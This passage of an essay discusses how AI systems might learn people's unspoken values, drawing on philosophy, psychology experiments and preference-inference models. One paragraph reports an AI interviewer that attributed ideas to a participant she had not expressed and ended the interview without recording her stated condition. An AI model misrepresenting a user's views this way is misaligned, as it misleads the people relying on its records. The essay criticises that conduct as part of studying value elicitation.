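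This test is too strict as a test of what people value, because people can have bad values. Ron's view of whose lives count is appalling, but it is his, and a learning system that left it out would misdescribe him. Arpaly could agree, since she is asking when people deserve praise, not what they value. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses a popular family of views that join the two questions by holding people responsible for exactly the conduct that reveals their true values, endorsed or not. It concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about "real selves". Huck could then deserve praise for helping Jim even if we never decided whether he valued Jim's freedom.

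If a value is something a person both cares about and treats as a standard for judging actions, Huck's concern for Jim meets only the first condition, because he judges himself by Miss Watson's rights. The reasons test checks for caring and the endorsement test checks for the standard, so we should expect them to give different results for Huck.

### A sense that something is wrong

Rietveld's *Situated normativity* (2008) concerns people who act well without deliberating. People in an elevator, for example, immediately stand at a suitable distance from one another. Rietveld uses **situated normativity** to mean the ability to tell better from worse, or correct from incorrect, in a particular situation. His main examples come from Ludwig Wittgenstein, such as an architect who sees that a door is wrong and corrects its design at once. Wittgenstein uses the term "directed discontent" for the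 architect's dissatisfaction with this particular door, which prompts him to improve it.

*Inviting complementary perspectives on situated normativity in everyday life* (Klaassen, Rietveld and Topal, 2009) extends the idea to dealings between people. In its example, Mary is chatting cheerfully with a friend when another friend, Andra, walks in looking miserable. Mary's mood and expression change instantly, and she is ready to comfort Andra before thinking about it. Klaassen and his coauthors call this kind of response appreciation, and distinguish it from judging, which is more detached and deliberate. They also think the contexts are too complex for anyone to make fully explicit what appreciation consists of.

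Rietveld holds that reliable participation in a shared custom makes such responses correct or incorrect, not the ability to put them into words. This suggests a **felt test**, by which a reaction belongs to a person's values if it is a felt sense that something in the situation is better or worse, it moves her to put things right, and she acquired it by taking part in a shared practice.

This closely fits the nurse, who hears "let's wait and see" and feels that something is wrong before she can say what. Huck also feels that something is wrong, but his community's custom is to return runaway slaves, so he qualifies only if we count his friendship with Jim as a practice of its own. The smoker feels a tension that lighting up relieves, but he probably doesn't qualify, because a craving can make a cigarette attractive without making it seem the right response to anything.

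The manager seems to pass this test. He meets an applicant, feels something is slightly off, and relaxes when he moves on to the next one. If his colleagues hire the same way, he reliably takes part in the firm's custom.

Michael Brownstein argues in *The Implicit Mind* that tact and bias come from the same kind of mental state. A feature of the situation creates a tension, which prompts behavior that relieves it. For example, a visitor who enters a gallery too close to a huge painting will step back, perhaps without noticing. In an earlier paper, *The normativity of automaticity* (2012), Brownstein and Madva criticized the philosopher Tamar Gendler for overstating how insensitive such automatic responses are to norms. That sensitivity is reassuring in the nurse's case but much less so in the manager's, where the norm may be a bad one.

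Brownstein also thinks that people can have conflicting cares, so the manager might care about equality and also, without realizing it, about something opposed to it. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts this in his review of Brownstein's book, *The Implicit Mind*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He points out that biases often appear only in very specific circumstances. A bias that has disappeared in one setting can return at full strength in another that is only trivially different. Levy thinks a reaction this narrow is a poor candidate for something a person cares about.

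Psychologists have tried to detect such biases directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* describes experiments in which most participants responded faster to words such as "lazy" after seeing the word "black" than after "white". Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski defend this research in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, but they acknowledge that such measures seem to correlate only weakly with behavior on average. A company that wanted to know whether its manager was biased would learn more from looking at whom he has hired.

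If Levy is right, we may be able to distinguish the manager's reaction from the nurse's tact without first deciding which of them has good reasons. The nurse's tact is part of a broader pattern that also appears away from the bedside. If the manager's reaction occurs only in the first seconds of an interview, and he is dismayed to learn of it, we have little reason to call it something he cares about. But if he also enjoys jokes about the group and makes excuses when he sees his record, the prejudice is probably one of his values, and his belief in equality, even if sincere, may be shallower.

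### How the cases come out

| Reaction | Endorsement test | Reasons test | Felt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huck's reluctance to betray Jim | No, he is ashamed of it | Yes on Arpaly's reading, no on Bennett's | Unclear, because local custom opposes it |
| The smoker's craving | No | No | Probably not |
| The manager's snap judgment | No, once he learns of it | No | Yes, if his colleagues share it |
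| The nurse's tact | Yes, as far as she has noticed it | Yes, where it responds to what matters to the patient | Yes |

The nurse passes every test, so the premise that values consist partly in unspoken responses seems to hold for much of what she does on any of the accounts. It doesn't hold for everything she does, since her tact may include habits she would disown. The endorsement test seems too narrow because it excludes Huck's response, and the felt test seems too broad because it includes the manager's. The reasons test gives the results most of us want, but partly because we already agree that slavery and ethnic prejudice are wrong.

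### McDowell on what a kind person knows

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) would separate the nurse from Huck in another way. It describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person need not think of her action as kind, or even have the word. She only needs to see it as "the thing to do". The nurse sees her pauses in roughly that way, while Huck is convinced that helping Jim is not the thing to do.

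McDowell denies that anyone could write down what the kind person knows. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We tend to assume that her judgment follows from a universal principle together with the facts of the case.
2. But however carefully someone draws up a moral code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind.
3. It may seem that without a principle her judgments can't be consistent.
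4. That worry rests on a mistake about what keeps people consistent even when they do follow a rule.
5. So her judgments can be consistent, and can amount to knowledge, although no set of principles captures them.

McDowell defends the fourth step with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been adding 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, insisting that he is going on as before. His answers up to 1000 were correct, and so was his remark that he was adding 2 each time. Any finite stretch of behavior fits more than one continuation. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that our pupils will write 1002, but that this confidence rests on shared human reactions, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, and not on a mechanism in the pupil's mind that guarantees the next step.

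When two concerns conflict, McDowell's kind person sees which one matters without consulting a ranking. If her friend is in trouble on the night of a party, she sees the trouble as the fact that matters and goes to the friend. McDowell says that for a virtuous person the opposing considerations are silenced rather than outweighed, so for the moment they give her no reason at all. His account of seeing what matters fits the nurse's Tuesday, when the daughter's flight stood out to her. But silencing seems too strong, because the nurse probably still felt that the woman had a claim to the truth.

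The number series example can remove an objection to uncodified knowledge, but it can't show that kindness is uncodifiable, because "Add 2" is about as well codified as anything could be, as McDowell accepts. His case that kindness is uncodifiable relies on our agreeing that any adult moral outlook goes beyond the rules we could write for it. He also makes kindness harder to codify by requiring that a virtue lead only to right conduct. A kind person must then know when one person's rights matter more than another person's feelings, so a code of kindness would have to be a code for the whole of ethics.

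Defenders of moral principles can reply that McDowell's objection to mechanical application counts only against principles that are supposed to work without judgment, which they needn't defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) helps to make this reply precise. It distinguishes *standards*, which explain why actions are right or wrong, from *guides*, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market but is useless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is good advice. A guide can be useful even if applying it takes judgment. "Tell patients the truth" helps the nurse decide what to do, although she still has to work out how and when to tell them.

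Some philosophers doubt even modest principles, because the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. A remark's humor may be a reason to make it at a party but a reason to keep quiet at a funeral. A patient's fear may be a reason for the nurse to slow down or to end his suspense. But a longer rule could still include whatever makes the difference, as with the hospital's list of principles.

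Both sides generally accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In principle, then, an enormous list could match every set of facts with a verdict, but neither side would call the list a principle, because it would explain nothing. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the verdicts must also follow a pattern. We may condemn a broken promise, approve when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and condemn it again when we learn that many more people died as a result. People learn to make such judgments from a limited number of examples and then agree about many new ones, so they must have picked up some pattern in the facts. McDowell would answer that teaching changes which situations strike the learner as similar, without the learner ever having to guess at a formula. He could be right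 about the learner even if the pattern exists, and a learning system could use the pattern even if no one had stated it.

### What a learning system would have to judge

A system that used the endorsement test would mostly have to ask people what they endorse. Behavior can also show this, as when the smoker throws a full packet in the bin, but he may buy another that evening, and the natural way to find out which act he endorses is to ask him. So the test leads back to stated preferences. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is and feels washed clean, but then tears it up. An assistant that served the wishes he endorsed would have posted the letter, with disastrous results.

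The timing of the question matters too. In The Brains Blog's *An Ethics of Spontaneity*, Brownstein grants that Huck would have been better off if he had also believed that slavery was wrong, but argues that even perfect deliberation can sometimes undermine ethical action. If the nurse had to decide at the bedside whether she endorsed her pity, the patient might see her deciding, so it would be better to ask her afterwards.

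The reasons test doesn't depend on what people say, but it requires a judgment that the data don't contain. Suppose the recordings show that the nurse pauses longer when a patient's hands shake, and that the manager ends interviews sooner when applicants have certain kinds of surname. A system could learn to predict both. To call the first tact and the second prejudice, it would need to know that fear is a reason to slow down and that a surname is not a reason to hurry. Arpaly says that a full account of moral worth has to wait until we know what makes actions right. The felt test has the same gap, because a shared custom can be unjust and someone trained in it will still feel real discomfort.

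The designers could make part of the judgment themselves by forbidding the system to copy any response to ethnicity. That would settle the manager's case, because most people already agree about it. It wouldn't help if the nurse were gentler with men who reminded her of her father, which some people would call favoritism and others kindness.

Alternatively, the system could learn which reasons are good from what other people say about them, but its judgments would then be only as good as those people's morality. A system trained on what white Missourians wrote in the 1840s would probably have classified Huck's conscience as sound and his sympathy as a weakness.

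Bennett thinks people should check their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War changed his mind about the glory of dying for one's country. But Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always prevail, since a mother who can't bear her sick child's screams may be wrong to keep the doctor away. A learning system could help, even without knowing which reasons are good, by pointing out to someone that he keeps failing to do what he says he ought to do. He would still have to be willing to reconsider the principle. Huck noticed the conflict without help, but he never considered that what he had been taught might be wrong. He decided to give up on morality and do whatever came handiest.

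## What people can and cannot report about what they value

Huck could say exactly what he thought he owed Miss Watson, but not why he couldn't betray Jim. If other people resemble him, a learning system that relies on stated preferences will miss much of what they value. Psychologists have studied this inability to explain oneself for about half a century. Their experiments are evidence of several different failures that can look alike in an interview, though writers often cite the experiments together as proof that people don't know their own minds.

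A nurse may not know what caused her choice. She may say she put off talking to a patient so that the patient's daughter could be there, when she was tired and would have put off anyone. She may also hold a standard she can't state, as when she recognizes deceptive remarks but can't say what they have in common. Or she may have no settled standard until somebody asks. If an interviewer asks whether a patient's brother should ever hear the news before the patient's wife, she may work out an answer on the spot and believe she has always thought so.

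The premise that people cannot fully state what they value depends on cases where they hold a standard but can't state it. If the nurse is only wrong about causes, her account of her standards could still be complete. If she has no standard on some question, there isn't yet one for a learning system to miss.

### Stockings, detergent and a teacher's accent

The best-known case against trusting people's explanations comes from a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

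In another study, 81 male students memorized pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

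In a third study, which comes closer to the nurse's work, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But the accent was the same in both versions, which suggests that disliking him made them find it irritating. Similarly, the nurse might blame her distrust of a doctor on his mumbling, when the mumbling bothers her because she already distrusts him.

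Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They add that their expectations hardly helped them find such situations, because their own guesses about the influences were no better than the participants' reports.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), revive an old objection to the stocking study. People tend to look along a row from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair if it is no worse. If the stockings are identical, she will choose the last pair even though she is judging quality. She is then right when she says she chose by quality and denies that she chose by position. Similarly, someone who sees several apartments during the week and rents the last one, which she saw on Thursday, has not been unconsciously influenced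 by the day. This is a good explanation, but nobody asked the shoppers how they had compared the stockings, and it doesn't explain the finding about the teacher's accent.

Even at face value, these studies show only that people can be wrong about what causes their behavior. An item's position on the right-hand side of a table can influence people's choices, but nobody values that position. Similarly, if the hospital's records showed that the nurse was more patient before lunch than after, the hospital would have learned something she couldn't have reported, but it wouldn't have discovered one of her values.

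### Homes and films

Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people explain their own behavior no better than an onlooker could. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with better methods and much larger samples. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

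In two studies of homes, with 300 recruits each, the correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.57 in a third study of the same size, in which people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch a trailer for one of their choices. About half the people in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly.

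People were less good at saying how they had combined the features, such as whether they had looked only at the most important one. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method correctly, when about 17 percent would be expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues then showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights and method. These observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices.

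The results surprised decision scientists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 of them to predict the average correlation for homes, the mean guess was 0.44 overall and 0.32 among senior faculty.

This is strong evidence against the sweeping claim that people don't know why they choose as they do. But the conditions were favorable, because the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing and gave them a list of the features that could matter. Nobody has written such a list for the nurse. If one included how long a patient takes to answer a simple question, she might be able to say quite accurately how much weight she gives that. Her confidence in her account would be little evidence that it was accurate, however. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who thought of themselves as insightful were no more accurate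 than others.

### Jam and posters

Asking people for reasons can also change what they prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The ratings of students who hadn't given reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for those who had. Newell and Shanks discuss these results in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a book excerpt in The MIT Press Reader. In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Students who analyzed their reasons and students who evaluated every feature of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than the control group did.

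Newell and Shanks point out that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have been describing faded memories. Five people in an early version of the study gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but that is too few people to settle the question. One can also question using agreement with experts as the standard, since someone who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake.

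Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, answered the last point by letting people judge their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters (a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones). Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home. Of the 21 who hadn't given reasons, 20 chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

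About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter called to ask whether the students still had their posters, whether they had hung them up, and how much they liked them now. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of a funny cat poster is easier to put into words than the appeal of a Monet. In their view, students who had to explain themselves said what was easy to say and formed a preference to match, then regretted their choice once they went back to judging pictures in their usual way.

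If this is right, the students had a fairly stable way of judging pictures and misdescribed it when asked, as the premise about unstated values requires. It also recalls Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he attends to his fingers. But perhaps people simply tire of a joke in a caption sooner than they tire of a Monet. The experiment can't rule this out, because only one person in the control group took a humorous poster. Tiring of the joke can't fully explain the result either, since even the students who gave reasons and took a Monet or a Van Gogh were less satisfied than control students who took one. Wilson and colleagues' own explanation doesn't predict this, because most of those students probably took the poster they would have taken anyway. The researchers reached only 40 people by telephone, so the result is suggestive at best, and a much larger repetition would be more useful than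 further argument.

The study mainly suggests that the hospital would do better to ask the nurse for her rule again after a month on the ward. At the end of a long interview, she may give the rule that is easiest to say, and she may even follow it for a week.

### Defending the opposite view

Some experiments suggest that people's views are less settled than they think. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 study in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice, and people gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Researchers call this failure to notice the swap **choice blindness**.

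Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. The clipboard was rigged so that when a participant folded the first page over the back, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper, revealing reversed versions of some of the statements beside the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenters then asked each person to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which were now beside reversed statements.

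Participants corrected, or later said they had noticed, just under half of the reversals. But 69 percent accepted at least one of their two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed nearly a third of the changes. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Politically active people noticed more changes in statements about current issues than in statements of general principles.

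Other researchers have found the same effect. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which 54 participants left 39 percent of the altered answers uncorrected. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used political statements in Argentina, face to face and online, in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. People were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, which suggests some trace of the original opinion remained. Unlike researchers in Sweden, Rieznik and colleagues found no change in how people intended to vote.

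Some people probably had no settled view on the altered statements and made one up when asked to defend it, but a person can argue for both sides of a general statement and still have firm values. One of the principles said that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. Most of us care about both, and a number from 1 to 9 is a poor record of how we weigh them. The nurse might rate "honesty matters more than comfort" at 7, defend the opposite ten minutes later without noticing, and still never tell a dying man that he will be fine. Her failure to notice would be good evidence that the rating scale hadn't measured her standard, and weaker evidence that she had none.

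### "I just know it's wrong"

Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tried to elicit moral judgments that people couldn't support with reasons. They told about thirty students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once while traveling. The two use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said it was wrong and gave reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child or of emotional damage. The interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many participants then dropped their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this **moral dumbfounding** and took it to show that moral reasons mostly come after moral intuitions. The study has been very influential, although the team never formally published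 it.

Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They asked participants whether they believed the story, and many did not accept that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which the earlier interviewers had not treated as a reason. Once the researchers took account of these answers, very few participants still seemed to be judging without a reason.

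This seems to be a serious problem for Haidt's interpretation. A person who thinks such affairs end badly has a good reason to object, and an interviewer who disallows that reason hasn't shown that the person lacks one. She may stop repeating it only to avoid seeming rude or slow. The same could happen to the nurse if her interviewer said, "But suppose you knew for certain that telling him at once would do no harm." She has never known that for certain about anyone, and her judgment may depend on not knowing it.

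Even if some participants really had nothing more to say, they might have held a standard they couldn't put into words, or felt disgust with no standard behind it. Haidt's interviews can't separate these possibilities, because both would lead a person to say "I just know".

### When explaining does no harm

Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons ended up much less satisfied with their posters than those who didn't. The difference was small among students with more training. The comparison involved only about thirty people, and the difference between the two groups fell short of statistical significance. But it fits with an earlier study by Wilson and others, in which analyzing their reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of knowledgeable people. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject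 well have mostly consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons come to mind will usually support what they already thought. Training may also supply vocabulary. A professional taster can describe what is wrong with a jam more precisely than most students can.

Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Newell and Shanks mention 13 stockbrokers whose stated reasons for picking stocks correlated only 0.34 with the factors that seemed to drive their choices. They think the usual method is partly to blame, because people have to put numbers on their priorities once, after hundreds of judgments. More careful questioning has produced better results. In one study they describe, general practitioners made prescribing decisions about 130 invented patients. Ten months later, each doctor picked, from 12 bar charts showing how different doctors had weighed the information, the three that seemed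 most like their own approach. The three included the doctor's own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

People may therefore recognize a description of their own judgment that they couldn't have written. If an interviewer showed the nurse twelve accounts of how nurses break bad news, she might pick out the one that describes her.

Structured interviews look even more promising. Researchers used them to draw out how 19 flight instructors made their judgments, and for 12 of the instructors, the resulting description predicted their judgments better than weights calculated from the judgments themselves. In other studies, the calculated weights nearly always predicted better. These studies were an early version of the comparison between written criteria and trained models. Although the sample was small, the instructors' interviews are some of the best evidence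 that patient questioning can get past "it depends on the person", and that people can report some of what they at first fail to say.

### An interviewer that asks about attention

Wilson and colleagues also report that concentrating on a feeling, without trying to explain it, doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way listing reasons does. An interviewer might therefore learn more by asking what people notice than by asking why they chose. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built an AI interviewer on roughly this idea, though they took it from the philosophy of choice. They adapt Taylor's idea of strong evaluation and count a criterion for a choice as a value only if it matters to the person for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and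 that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects something they cherish.

In one study, 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what the reply should take into account. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. People who all value "honesty" can end up with quite different cards. One person attends to the limits of the evidence, another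 to how the listener might misunderstand, and another to whether the words feel true as she says them.

Klingefjord and colleagues then combined the cards in what they call a **moral graph**. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from living by one card to living by another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the first card to the second. Each arrow applied only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. In the parenting case, participants thought that a person who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had grown wiser, because discipline was meant to give a sense of achievement and curiosity served that aim. To find the wisest cards, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. It gives more weight to an arrow if it comes from a card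 that many arrows point to.

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent of participants ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, 89 percent thought its position was fair. "Informed Autonomy", the most common card among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose toward the top as more people took part, although nobody had marked those participants as experts.

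*Full-Stack Alignment*, a later and more theoretical paper that shares authors with the moral graph study, argues that neither utility functions nor unstructured text can represent values well. It calls for "thick" models of value, with enough structure for a system to apply a value in a new setting. A values card is an early attempt at such a structure.

AI companies have begun to interview people on a large scale. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on 1,250 interviews its model Claude conducted with professionals about their work. About 65 percent described using AI mainly to work alongside them, and 35 percent mainly to do tasks for them. Anthropic's records of how people used Claude showed a nearly even split. The two groups of users were different, and people may rework what Claude gives them after the conversation ends, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their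 work. But the difference shows why a company would want to compare interviews with records of what people do.

### What an interview may add

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full, and it shows both what the method can recover and what it may invent. A participant begins by saying that abortion is murder. A tick-box survey would have recorded only her opposition. When the chatbot asks about her own life, she says that she once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion. She remembers being scared and not thinking through the consequences. Now she tries to consider how others would feel, and looks to the Bible for guidance. These details would help a system that had to talk to a frightened student.

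But the chatbot also attributes ideas to her that she hasn't expressed. When she says that she has matured in her faith and is no longer pro-choice, it replies that part of what she values seems to be "the process of maturation and reflection". She had said only that she used to be wrong. Its final card says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objects that this must apply only to Christians, because she believes that other religions are false. The chatbot assures her that the card is only about her. She objects again, then accepts the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanks her and ends the interview without adding her condition to the card, even though that condition was arguably the clearest statement of a standard in the conversation.

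Participants' approval of their cards is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who will defend the reverse of their own opinion, as in the choice blindness experiments, may also accept a well-written card that isn't quite theirs. Some participants did accept other people's cards, because the system merged similar values and showed participants an existing card when it found a match. Afterwards, 95 percent felt that the merged card represented them well. Participants were also just as likely to call a card wise for their question when it came from a different question (38.3 percent) as when it came from the same one (38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the cards generalize to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost anything. Researchers could test this with a swap like the one in the clipboard experiment,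 secretly giving some participants a card from someone with different values. If most of them approved it, the approval figures would be very weak evidence that the cards capture what people value.

The stories raise a similar worry, since GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A fairer test would include equally well-told stories in which someone moves in the opposite direction.

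Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have found words for something they already cared about, or formed a new conviction in fifteen minutes. Taylor thought the two are hard to separate because **articulation**, putting into words what guides one's judgment or action, partly shapes what it describes. The nurse might read a card about noticing "moments when a patient is ready to hear more", decide that she had already been doing this, and start to do it more often. If she still accepted the card after a month of difficult conversations, it would be reasonable to count this as one of her values, even if it was not one when the interview began.

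## What recorded choices leave undetermined

By the end of that month, the hospital would also have records of whom the nurse told at once, whom she kept waiting, and for how long. These records may not distinguish her from the colleague who is kind only to get good ratings, though they might seem to be better evidence than anything she says, since people are often wrong about their own motives.

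### Choice without psychology

Samuelson meant revealed preference to free economics from guesses about mental states. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives a textbook example. A shopper buys three apples and four oranges when she could have bought five apples and two oranges for the same money. The economist concludes that she prefers the first bundle and gives it a higher number, called its utility. The numbers record only the order of her preferences, not the strength of any feeling. If her preferences are consistent and cover every pair of bundles, some set of numbers will fit everything she buys.

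The economist Amartya Sen argued that choices reflect beliefs, commitments and norms as well as preferences. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes an apple from the bowl when there are two but not when there is only one. She likes apples just as much in both cases, but taking the last one is rude. Sen also distinguished sympathy, in which another person's suffering upsets you and you may help partly to feel better yourself, from commitment, in which you help only because you think the suffering is wrong. Commitment may lead you to act against your own comfort, so a choice made from it is a poor guide to what would make you better off.

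The nurse's charts have the same problem. She may wait because she believes a patient's daughter is about to land, not knowing that the airline has cancelled the flight. She may tell another patient everything because a hospital rule requires it by the end of the shift. The charts would record only that she waited with one patient and told the other. Finer descriptions, such as "taking the last apple", would again help only an observer who already knew about manners and hospital rules.

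Mistaken or unknown beliefs can make someone's choices hard to predict even when an observer knows what that person is trying to achieve. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for AI agents that always choose what they expect to work best. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two accounts of how treatment, blood pressure and disease are related fit everything the doctors have observed, but they favor different treatments for the new patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the observations show only that the system must estimate one treatment's advantage over the other at between −0.4 and 0.8. This narrower range still includes values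 that favor either treatment, so the doctors can't tell which one the system would choose.

These limits don't apply exactly to people, who seldom choose so consistently. But if past behavior can leave an ideal chooser's next decision undetermined, we should expect it to leave the nurse's undetermined too when she moves to a ward with different patients.

### Ninety cases in a hundred

For a choice between two options, A and B, the Boltzmann model of noisy choice becomes

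P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is how much more the person values A than B, and β is how reliably she follows that difference.

Suppose the charts cover 100 patients, and the nurse told 90 of them everything at once and made 10 wait. The odds of telling at once were then 9 to 1. In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds equals βΔ, so βΔ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. We can therefore calculate the product of β and Δ from the charts, but not either value separately.

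| β | Δ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | She favors telling and follows that preference fairly reliably |
| 0.5 | 4.39 | She favors telling twice as strongly but follows the preference half as reliably |
| −1 | −2.20 | She favors waiting and usually does the opposite of what she favors |

All three rows predict that she will tell 90 percent of her patients. More charts of the same kind would make the 2.20 figure more precise, but would not provide evidence for one row over another.

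The difference between the first two rows is often harmless, like the difference between feet and meters, but it matters when reliability can change. Suppose the nurse tells only 75 in 100 patients everything at once on night shifts. The odds are now 3 to 1, so βΔ has halved to ln 3, or about 1.10. Either she cares half as much about telling people at night, or she cares just as much but tiredness has made her half as reliable. A system designed to act as she would when rested would have to distinguish between the two.

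Designers exclude the third row by requiring β to be positive. This is sensible, since hardly anyone consistently does the opposite of what she wants. But their reason comes from general knowledge of people, and they couldn't have learned it from the nurse's charts.

### Skill that looks like error

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences from a series of choices. Both often use the same formula but explain the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists usually assume that the person makes no mistakes and that her choices only look random because the observer can't see part of each option's value to her. Machine learning researchers often build the randomness into the person's goal, as if she wanted some variety in what she does. When the formula is the same,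 a good fit to the data can't show which explanation is right.

This matters for tacit skill. Suppose the nurse decides all 100 cases by where the patient looks when she sits down. She tells everything at once to the 90 who look at her, and waits with the 10 who look at the door. She follows her own standard every time, but because nobody charts where patients look, her skill appears in the model as a 10 percent error rate.

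A system that "corrected" this error would tell every patient immediately. If the nurse was right to wait, the system would be wrong in exactly the 10 cases that called for her skill. It would still agree with her 90 percent of the time, which the hospital might find acceptable. A system that copied her apparent inconsistency, by telling a random 90 percent of patients immediately, would agree with her only 82 percent of the time on average, so it would score worse than the system that ignored her skill.

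The economists' explanation would at least stop the designers from calling her decisions to wait mistakes, but they still wouldn't know whom to wait with. The usual formula also assumes that the hidden influences are unrelated from one occasion to the next, but a patient who looks at the door today will probably do so again tomorrow. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and attribute it to the need to keep computation manageable.

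Video could reveal the cue, and the designers would then see that she told all of the 90 and waited with all of the 10. But because she would then make no apparent errors, they couldn't use the model to tell how strong her preferences are. A larger value of βΔ always fits a perfect record better than a smaller one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a similar limit for someone who is still learning what to do. If an observer assumes only that the learner does about as well as possible in the long run, he can generally learn only which action she prefers in each situation. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can also infer from her mistakes how she ranks the alternatives. But she would have to know the value of every option perfectly to make mistakes in the proportions this assumes.

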